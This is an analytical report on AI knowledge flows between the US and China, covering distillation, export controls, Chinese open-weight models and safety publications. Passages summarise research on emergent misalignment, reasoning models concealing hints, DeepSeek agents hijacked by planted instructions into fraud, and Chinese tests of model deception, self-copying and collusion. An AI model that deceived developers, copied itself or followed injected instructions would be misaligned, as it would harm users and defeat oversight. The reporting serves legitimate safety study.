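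Exchange counts are also a poor measure of what a student model learned. Some of the exchanges in the table were used to answer customers, write research software or grade other models' work. Zhipu used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

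The agencies say that Moonshot distilled Fable 5, then Anthropic's best widely available model, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable in the second week of June, withdrew it on 12 June and restored it at the start of July. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Fable had been generally available for about three weeks at most. That is long enough to refine a nearly finished model, but Fable can hardly account for most of K3's abilities. Moonshot says that K3's design, along with better data and training methods, made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. The company had published two of the design changes before it announced K3.

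Bessent said in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". This is plausible for a company that only distils, since imitation mostly brings a student closer to its teacher. DeepSeek's researchers similarly wrote in the R1 paper that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. But Chinese companies also work on both. Their models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind in cyberattack skills, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Distillation and Chinese research could each explain some of that narrowing.

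Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that TikTok's owner barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If the report is right, at least one Chinese company thought the method valuable and did without it. A proper test of how much distillation helps would require training the same model with and without the harvested answers, which only the accused companies could do. Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a rougher test. The company said in October that, in early results, they had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect, according to EconoTimes. If Chinese models keep improving at the same rate, distillation probably mattered less than Anthropic believes.

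Distillation went on without a joint agency and would presumably continue with one, so it is not a drawback of creating one. But it affects whether Americans would trust Chinese members. A joint agency would probably let members use what they learn only for safety, and the two governments do not even agree on whether covert distillation is wrong. Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from its own, and that such a model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges collected to train it contain little about those subjects. If that is right, Chinese companies have been getting the American knowledge that most worries Washington, and less of the safety knowledge that a joint agency would exist to share.

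### What American laboratories keep back

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or computing power, citing competition and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the training data, parameter counts and training time for several of their largest systems, according to Secure Privacy's summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

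*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. Companies disclosed least about training data and computing power. Meta, whose Llama models had helped many Chinese laboratories, dropped from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral dropped from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

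Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition uses new indicators and scores Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But the average also makes the leading laboratories look more open than they are. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models, which is the information a rival would most like to have.

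American laboratories also restrict who may use their strongest models. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public. It widely sells Fable, which Newsday reported is a limited form of the same model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil Mythos, whereas Chinese companies repeatedly targeted the models on general sale. Restricting access seems to protect a model much better than terms of service do.

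The American government is starting to gather its own knowledge of AI models through voluntary pre-release reviews. The White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, and the reviewers will presumably learn things about unreleased models that are unavailable to both China and the American public.

### The order of June 2026

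For eighteen days in June 2026, the United States restricted all foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to press reports, an American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

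On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order, but only for Mythos. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and it planned to restore access the next day.

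The order made little difference to China's lawful access, because Anthropic already refused Chinese customers. Users in allied countries lost much more. The order matters to a joint agency mainly for legal reasons. The Commerce Department had long held that a foreigner who uses software remotely, without receiving its code, has not received an export. In the June letter, the department treated remote use of a model as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, and the order's withdrawal left that question open. If the department has this power, an American laboratory might need a licence before letting a joint agency's foreign staff question one of its models, whether those staff are British, Japanese or Chinese.

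### What China can and cannot get now

China can freely obtain Western academic research, published code, the weights of models such as Llama, public safety reports and frameworks, and evaluation software such as Inspect. Its best laboratories use this material well, though some Chinese officials and smaller companies may have missed it or may be unable to judge it.

Chinese companies can also get answers from American models sold to the public, although the American developers try to block them. The safeguards that Anthropic introduced in 2026 may make those answers less useful for training.

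Chinese researchers do not have comparable access to the weights and training methods of the leading closed models, to models that American companies offer only to selected users, or to unpublished safety tests and the experience of the people who ran them. A safety agency would not need the weights or training methods, but it might ask its American members to share the unpublished tests and the testers' experience.

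## What the West obtains from Chinese open-weight models

Chinese laboratories started by building on Meta's Llama, but by 2025 American companies and universities were building on Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. Anything they learn this way doesn't depend on a joint agency, so it belongs in p on the Western side of the marginal-gain formula.

### How widely the West uses Chinese models

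Most open-weight models pass through Hugging Face, an American website where developers post models for others to download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads there in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8%. Independent developers and community groups accounted for much of the rest. The Chinese lead was larger among derivatives, which are models retrained or adapted from existing ones. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that 63% of new derivatives in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Qwen alone had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026.

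Download counts are a rough guide to use, because a server that downloads the same file repeatedly is counted each time. They also show little about who is downloading, and many Qwen users are in China. OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose, measured use more directly. In its 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Chinese open-weight models handled about 13% of the text in an average week and nearly 30% in some weeks, up from 1.2% in late 2024. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers and hobbyists, and live all over the world.

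Martin Casado, a partner at the same firm, told The Economist in August 2025 that there was an 80% chance that a start-up pitching with an open-weight model was using a Chinese one. The figure was widely repeated, but Casado later explained that only 20% to 30% of the start-ups used open-weight models at all, so the share using Chinese models was closer to a fifth.

Some Western companies have named the models they use, although not always willingly.

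| Model family | Western company | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Airbnb, October 2025 | Chief executive Brian Chesky said its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen |
| DeepSeek | Perplexity, February 2025 | Retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects that Beijing censors, then released the result |
| Kimi | Cursor, March 2026 | Built its Composer 2 programming model on Kimi K2.5, and said so only after users noticed |
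| GLM | Cerebras, November 2025 | Offered GLM-4.6 to programmers, running on its own chips |

American companies also distil Chinese models. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows this, and Nvidia used R1's answers to train some of its Nemotron models in 2025. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta was distilling Qwen and other companies' models. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission, but in these cases the Chinese developers have agreed to it.

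The US government has started to discourage some of this use. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an order from the Department of Homeland Security that bars DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert note that the order leaves unclear what happens to models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, such as Nemotron.

Researchers rely on Chinese models too. Wired reported in December 2025 that hundreds of papers at that year's NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had used Qwen. Many of those papers had Chinese authors, so the number overstates American dependence. Western researchers' own work with the models is better evidence of what they gain.

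### What researchers do with the weights

A researcher who uses a closed model through its developer's service has to accept the developer's rules. The developer can see the researcher's questions, block some of them, or replace the model halfway through an experiment. With downloaded weights, the researcher can run any test in private and repeat it years later on exactly the same model. The researcher can also retrain the model and study its internals by recording the numbers that pass between its layers.

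Work on emergent misalignment has used all of these freedoms. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Although the training had nothing to do with ethics, the models then gave some disturbing answers to ordinary questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved most like GPT-4o among the open-weight models the group tried, though it gave such answers much less often. The group could retrain GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service but could not examine its internal workings.

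In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, studied the problem further by training Qwen models on bad medical advice, dangerous sports tips or reckless financial advice. Some gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while still writing coherently, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In a companion paper, the group compared the internal activity of a misaligned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with that of the original. The difference was largely a single direction, a fixed pattern across thousands of internal numbers. Removing that pattern as the model ran stopped most of the bad answers, even in versions trained on other kinds of bad advice.

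The second group also reproduced the effect in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, so it could have done the work without Qwen. Qwen was convenient because Alibaba had released the same design in many sizes, which lets researchers test whether an effect grows with model size. If Alibaba had released nothing, this research would probably have been slower and used weaker models.

Anthropic, a leading American laboratory, has learned about safety from a Chinese release. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), its researchers tested whether models that reason step by step in writing are honest about how they reach their answers. They slipped hints into test questions and examined the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. DeepSeek's R1 disclosed using the hint in 39% of those cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%. R1 was useful for comparison because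 DeepSeek lets users read its full reasoning, whereas OpenAI showed only summaries.

### What the American government has learned

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests Chinese models without needing their developers' permission. For an evaluation published in September 2025, it downloaded the weights of three DeepSeek models, ran the models on its own servers, and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

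CAISI found that the best DeepSeek model trailed the best American one on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. In one safety test, CAISI gave the models simple office tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In the simulation, some sent fraudulent emails or ran harmful software. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

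CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, and rated each the most capable Chinese model at its release. Kimi's answers were heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro's abilities were about eight months behind the American frontier, a wider gap than DeepSeek's own results had suggested.

The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, also promotes American technology, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the 2025 results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. CAISI therefore had some interest in an unflattering result. But anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and check the results, which is not true of most government findings about a rival's technology.

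China has no equivalent access to the weights of Claude or GPT, so the Chinese complaint of one-sidedness is justified on this point. But CAISI can download a Chinese model only when everyone else can, including criminals. It would need DeepSeek's cooperation to test a model before release or to learn which weaknesses the company already knew about. A joint agency might provide this kind of withheld information.

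### A method from a technical report

Chinese laboratories usually publish a technical report with a new model, and some of these reports are more informative than the weights. The best-known example is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in a February 2024 paper on mathematics and used it a year later to train R1.

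In this kind of training, it is hard to tell whether a score is good, because half marks may be impressive on a very hard problem but poor on an easy one. OpenAI's standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), handles this with a second model, often as large as the first, that learns to predict the score. Training the second model takes a lot of memory and computing power.

GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the training program compares each answer with the others in the group. If G answers receive the scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

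Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the G scores) / standard deviation of the G scores

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the model had been right seven times, each right answer would have an advantage of only about +0.4, and the single wrong one about −2.6. The rarer result therefore has the larger effect. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

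The program then adjusts the model's parameters so that words in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and words in the others less likely. To stop the model from changing too much at once, it maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

Here ρ is the new probability of a word divided by its old probability. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so with ε at 0.2 (a common choice), raising a good word's probability by more than 20% in one step doesn't improve the objective any further. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version, and β sets the penalty for drifting. PPO uses the same clipping, and GRPO's main novelty is how it calculates A.

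In the first paper, GRPO raised a small model's score on a standard set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. In the R1 work, DeepSeek's researchers took a model with no training in step-by-step reasoning and rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format. Its score on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to write long chains of reasoning and check its own work without being shown examples of either.

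Western developers adopted GRPO within weeks. Hugging Face added it to its free training software in January 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle switched one of its models from PPO to GRPO in February. Nvidia used it for Nemotron. In June the French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, with a modified version of GRPO that dropped the KL penalty and borrowed another change from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Magistral's score on the same school competition rose from about 27% to 74%.

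OpenAI probably gained much less. It had released a reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. When R1 appeared, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind that model. If so, DeepSeek gave the rest of the West ideas that OpenAI already had but had not shared. The value of a Chinese publication therefore depends a great deal on what its Western readers already know.

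### What a release leaves out

It is very hard to infer a model's training data from its weights, and this has already misled Western researchers. In 2025 a group at the University of Washington and other American institutions trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, which should have taught it nothing. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Random rewards did little to improve Llama or a model whose training data is public.

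A group led by researchers at Fudan University then offered a probable explanation, which is that Qwen had seen the test during training. When they showed the same Qwen model the first 60% of a problem from that test, it completed the rest word for word in more than half of cases, but it never did so on problems written after its release. Alibaba could settle the question by publishing the training data. Until it does, some Western conclusions about how models learn to reason may instead reflect what Qwen had memorised.

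Hidden training data matters for safety too. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of its tests, but more often when the request mentioned a subject Beijing considers sensitive. For one task set in Tibet, the rate was 27%. CrowdStrike could measure the effect because it had the weights, but without the training data it could only guess at the cause. It suggested that training R1 to follow the party line had damaged its behaviour elsewhere, much as in research on emergent misalignment. DeepSeek's researchers are better placed to find the cause and may already know it.

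Companies rarely publish their failed experiments, although these save rivals a good deal of time. The first version of the R1 paper was an exception and briefly described two approaches that had not worked. DeepSeek's V3 report states that the well-known figure of $5.6 million for training the model covers only the final run and excludes earlier research and trials.

A release also excludes the developer's internal tests, unless the company publishes some of them in a safety report. And Chinese companies do not release all their models. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its strongest model in September 2025, and ByteDance offers its leading Doubao models only as a service. Americans have no more access to these companies' unreleased models and internal tests than the Chinese have to OpenAI's.

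### Learning from a follower

Chinese models are still behind American ones, which limits what their releases can teach the leading laboratories about making models more capable. The seven-month average mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI, an American research group. Epoch compared the dates when American and Chinese models first reached the same overall score, and in January 2026 it estimated that the gap had ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to the average. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate of four to seven months is the most recent, but it covers only skill in cyberattacks.

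The gap may be smaller still for some tasks. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes Zhipu's GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. That is only one skill, so general estimates are a better guide to the overall gap. All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so the real gap is wider if American laboratories hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese laboratories do.

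Chinese laboratories can trail Western ones overall and still invent techniques the West lacks. They have fewer advanced chips and have worked hard on efficiency. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the excitement over DeepSeek was overdone, but he credited its V3 with real advances in how a model stores its working memory and divides work among specialised parts. The Information reported that month that Meta had set up several teams of engineers to find out how DeepSeek had made its models so cheaply.

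The gap matters less for safety. The discovery that planted instructions easily hijack DeepSeek's agents is useful even if the model is eight months old, because people are running it now. Other developers also learn that their own models may share the weakness. Western universities gain the most from these releases because they cannot examine the inside of Claude or GPT, and the strongest model they can examine is often Chinese.

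### Beijing considers controls

Western access to these models depends on Chinese companies wanting to release them and on Beijing letting them. In June 2026 Chinese officials began private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, and the state planning agency took part.

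According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, one of the ministry's aims was to keep Chinese technology and promising start-ups out of Western ownership. The ministry discussed limiting foreign downloads of weights and transfers of important training data abroad, but it would still have let foreign customers use the models as a service. RANE reports that officials also considered making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese AI technology.

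In Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping publicly called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating that line as a decision, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security while recognising that the two can conflict. In August, Webster thought Beijing had not yet settled on a balance between them.

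### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and Science Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026")). According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), the catalogue bans all exports of "prohibited" technologies and allows exports of "restricted" ones after a review.

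The largest models would be restricted. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, lists three tests, and a model that meets any one of them would need a licence:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first two thresholds are high compared with the models that made Chinese AI famous. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word), times the number of tokens in the training data. By that estimate, DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the compute threshold. V3 has 671 billion parameters in all, and Kimi K2 has a trillion. Newer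 models are bigger, but many will probably meet the ranking test before they reach either of the first two thresholds. The ranking test is also the vaguest of the three, since there are dozens of public evaluations and a model may rank ninth on one and thirtieth on another.

The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China calls core data, a legal category for information related to national security or the foundations of the economy. Models trained on less sensitive "important data" would need a licence whatever their size, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The draft would also restrict advanced agents, AI chip designs and the technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips.

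The announcement exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Nobody could recall weights that are already public, so the exemption mostly reassures people who use them. It does not cover a new release, because the weights are not yet public when the company posts them. The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences and similar conveniences, so that a company could in practice export as soon as it had filed. The controls would apply to installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own computers, but not to selling access to it over the internet.

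The bans and licence requirements are still proposals. The ministries invited comments until 15 November, and Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) also describes a consultation. Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October. Until the ministries formally revise the catalogue, a company does not need a licence merely because its model meets one of the thresholds.

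However, one requirement took effect immediately. From 16 October, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it exports any technology on the draft list, including a model that meets one of the thresholds. The ministry applies this to selling the technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad, or letting a foreigner take control of the company that owns it. The company must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price, which is easier to do for a sale than for a free download by thousands of strangers.

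Two companies appear to have registered within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The next day MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for some recently released models and some it expected to release, as reported in Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, Stan notes, so the account's post is the only evidence of its registration. The post's reference to "rights" is also a little misleading, because registration under the announcement is not a licence.

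### Will the large releases continue?

The draft alarmed many people who depend on Chinese models. Anyone who reads only the thresholds could reasonably conclude that large open releases are about to end, since models in the world's top ten are the kind foreign developers want. The ministry had also discussed limiting foreign downloads a few months earlier.

Brand and Lambert, who follow open-weight models closely, thought this reaction overblown because the document provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. They report another explanation, that the real target is the sale of Chinese start-ups to Western companies. Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of one such start-up, Manus, in April. The registration rules fit that explanation well, because a change of ownership is one of the few events they list.

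The evidence so far favours the milder reading. The spokesperson's promise is explicit, and MiniMax told investors that it had registered models it had not yet released, which it probably would not have done if it expected a ban. But these are early signs, because registration is temporary and nobody has yet tested the licensing system that would replace it. Even if licences were automatic, the ministry would know about each large release beforehand, and it could stop treating open-source releases as automatic without writing a new law. Catherine Thorbecke similarly judges in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now, but is making clear that it can.

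At present p is close to 1 for Chinese weights, so a joint agency that handed them over would add almost nothing for the West. If Chinese officials kept the best models in China, p would fall and even supervised access to those models would be new. The West would then have more to gain from an agency, at least on paper. But the same officials would decide what Chinese members could bring to it, so C would probably fall as well.

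The draft could also directly affect safety work. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. Testers use both kinds of tool to measure a model's hacking ability, so Chinese members of a joint agency might need a licence to share some of their most useful cyber tests and might be unable to share others. The spokesperson told Xinhua that work on international standards would qualify for automatic licences, which might cover part of the agency's work. The ministry also promised extra help for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Chinese experts might therefore find it easier to share safety knowledge through that Beijing-designed organisation than through a joint agency with Washington.

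## What Chinese safety publications reveal and leave out

Western researchers can test Chinese models themselves by downloading the weights, but they depend on papers, evaluation reports and official standards to learn about the developers' own tests. China publishes more of these documents every year, although its companies seldom disclose how a particular new model performed in tests for dangerous abilities.

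### How much China publishes

Concordia AI, which runs safety tests and advises on policy, regularly counts Chinese papers on frontier model safety. In 2024 it put the figure at nearly 15 a month. It counted about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Single months are a rough guide, but output has clearly grown fast.

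Concordia includes preprints and published papers. Its 2024 edition covered alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend), resistance to misuse, the inner workings of large models, tests for dangerous behaviour, and wider measures such as tracing the source of AI-generated content.

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory uses a much broader definition that includes algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. In 2024 it counted about 30,000 AI safety articles worldwide from 2017 to 2022. About 40% had American authors and 12% had Chinese ones. That is roughly 50 articles a month with Chinese authors, over three times Concordia's 2024 figure, even though the Georgetown count predates most of the growth that Concordia found. Any figure for Chinese safety research therefore needs to be quoted with the definition behind it.

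Of the 28 key research groups that Concordia identified in 2026, 20 were at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, had co-written about one paper in ten. EconoTimes also cites Nick Corvino, who argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that China has few full-time jobs and almost no charitable funding for independent safety researchers. University researchers mostly have to work with models that companies have already released, so even a large number of papers may contain little about what the companies know privately.

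### Testing for dangerous abilities

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published some of the most informative Chinese tests. Its July 2025 framework, written with Concordia, sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone is fit for ordinary release. One past the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and restricted use, and one past the "red line" should not be developed or released further until its makers have reduced the risk. To choose a zone, testers consider what the model can do, where people will use it and who might misuse it.

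The laboratory then applied the framework to about 20 Chinese and Western models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception of developers, self-copying, and collusion between models. The tests included hacking exercises, questions about faulty laboratory procedures, and attempts by a model to copy itself within a computer network. The researchers measured manipulation by how far conversations with a model changed the opinions of people or other models.

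No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and some reasoning models were in it for deception or self-copying. On biological and chemical risks, the researchers said only that they could not rule out the yellow zone for most models. That caution seems right, because a model that does well on questions about laboratory procedures may still be little help to someone trying to make a weapon.

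Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in his newsletter Import AI that these findings resembled those of Western laboratories. The overall results would therefore hold few surprises for a Western researcher. The thresholds and test designs are more useful, because they show where Chinese testers would draw the line between a worrying result and an unacceptable one. The laboratory updated the work in February 2026 with harder cyber scenarios and tests of agents that acquire new tools and memories as they work. The update concentrated on five areas, which did not include biological or chemical weapons.

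Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in November 2025, repeats its tests as new models appear. The tests cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. For each area, the platform combines a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards in a risk index. A powerful model that refuses nearly every dangerous request can therefore score better than a weaker one that refuses none. In May 2026 Concordia reported in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had just launched a new version of the platform, so changes in method may account for some of the rise.

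Concordia's platform is useful to Western testers mainly because it applies the same tests to Chinese and Western models, including models whose developers published no such results. But like CAISI, the American government's testing centre, Concordia mostly has to wait until a model is released before testing it.

### Filters from DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek published its most detailed safety evaluation in the 2025 Nature paper on R1. Besides Western benchmarks, its researchers used 1,120 questions of their own, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects such as discrimination and crime. They also tested the model in 50 languages and combined their questions with more than 2,000 jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

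They judged R1's own safety to be moderate, about the level of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Jailbreaks made every model they tested much more likely to give harmful answers, and open-weight models did worst. DeepSeek's own service has an extra filter that checks each conversation against a list of risky keywords. If the filter finds one, it sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. With the filter on, R1 compared well with the other models.

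The filter does not come with the downloaded weights, so a company that runs R1 itself has to build its own. The paper makes that easier by including the instructions DeepSeek's researchers give the reviewing model. They did not publish tests of whether R1 could carry out a cyberattack, help make a biological weapon or escape human control. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had privately tested its models for self-copying and cyberattack skills. If the report is right, DeepSeek holds the sort of information a joint agency might request.

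The evaluation also came late. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that contained no safety results, and added them during Nature's peer review. They were published in September, after people had been using the model for eight months.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, also from September 2025, is a family of small open-weight models that check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. Alibaba trained them on 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers, and they work in 119 languages and dialects. One version checks an answer once it is complete. Another checks each token as the chatbot writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through, but it is slightly less accurate.

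Qwen3Guard's most original feature is its treatment of borderline cases. Safety datasets often define harm differently, so Alibaba's researchers trained a strict classifier and a lenient one, and labelled an example "controversial" when their results differed. A company using Qwen3Guard can then decide whether to treat controversial material as safe or unsafe, and a children's tutoring service might reasonably choose differently from a crime-fiction website.

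Western companies can download and use Qwen3Guard immediately, and adapt its method to their own rules. But Meta and Google had already released similar tools, so it mainly adds better language coverage and a useful technique. Qwen3Guard is designed to catch harmful text and reveals little about whether Alibaba's strongest models could plan an attack or deceive their developers.

### What developers disclose with a new model

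These publications are exceptions. The research company SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of those 31 models had results published by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

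The 3.6% figure probably exaggerates the problem. Chinese developers release many small variants of the same model, and few companies anywhere published safety tests in 2021. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figure can't be used to compare them with American ones.

The most detailed source for that comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas, with a maximum score of 4.3. The table leaves out two of the areas, preparation for existential risks and company governance.

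| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | C |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Zhipu (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D- | D | C- |
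| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | D- | F |

The widest difference is in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish tests for risks such as cyberattacks, and explain in some detail how they get a model to show its full ability. The reviewers found little or nothing of substance from the three Chinese companies. Similarly, when CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking agents built on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, it had no results from Zhipu to compare with its own.

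All five American-owned companies have published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous, but none of the three Chinese companies has. Chinese developers could use the Shanghai laboratory's framework, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. The American frameworks are not very firm promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold.

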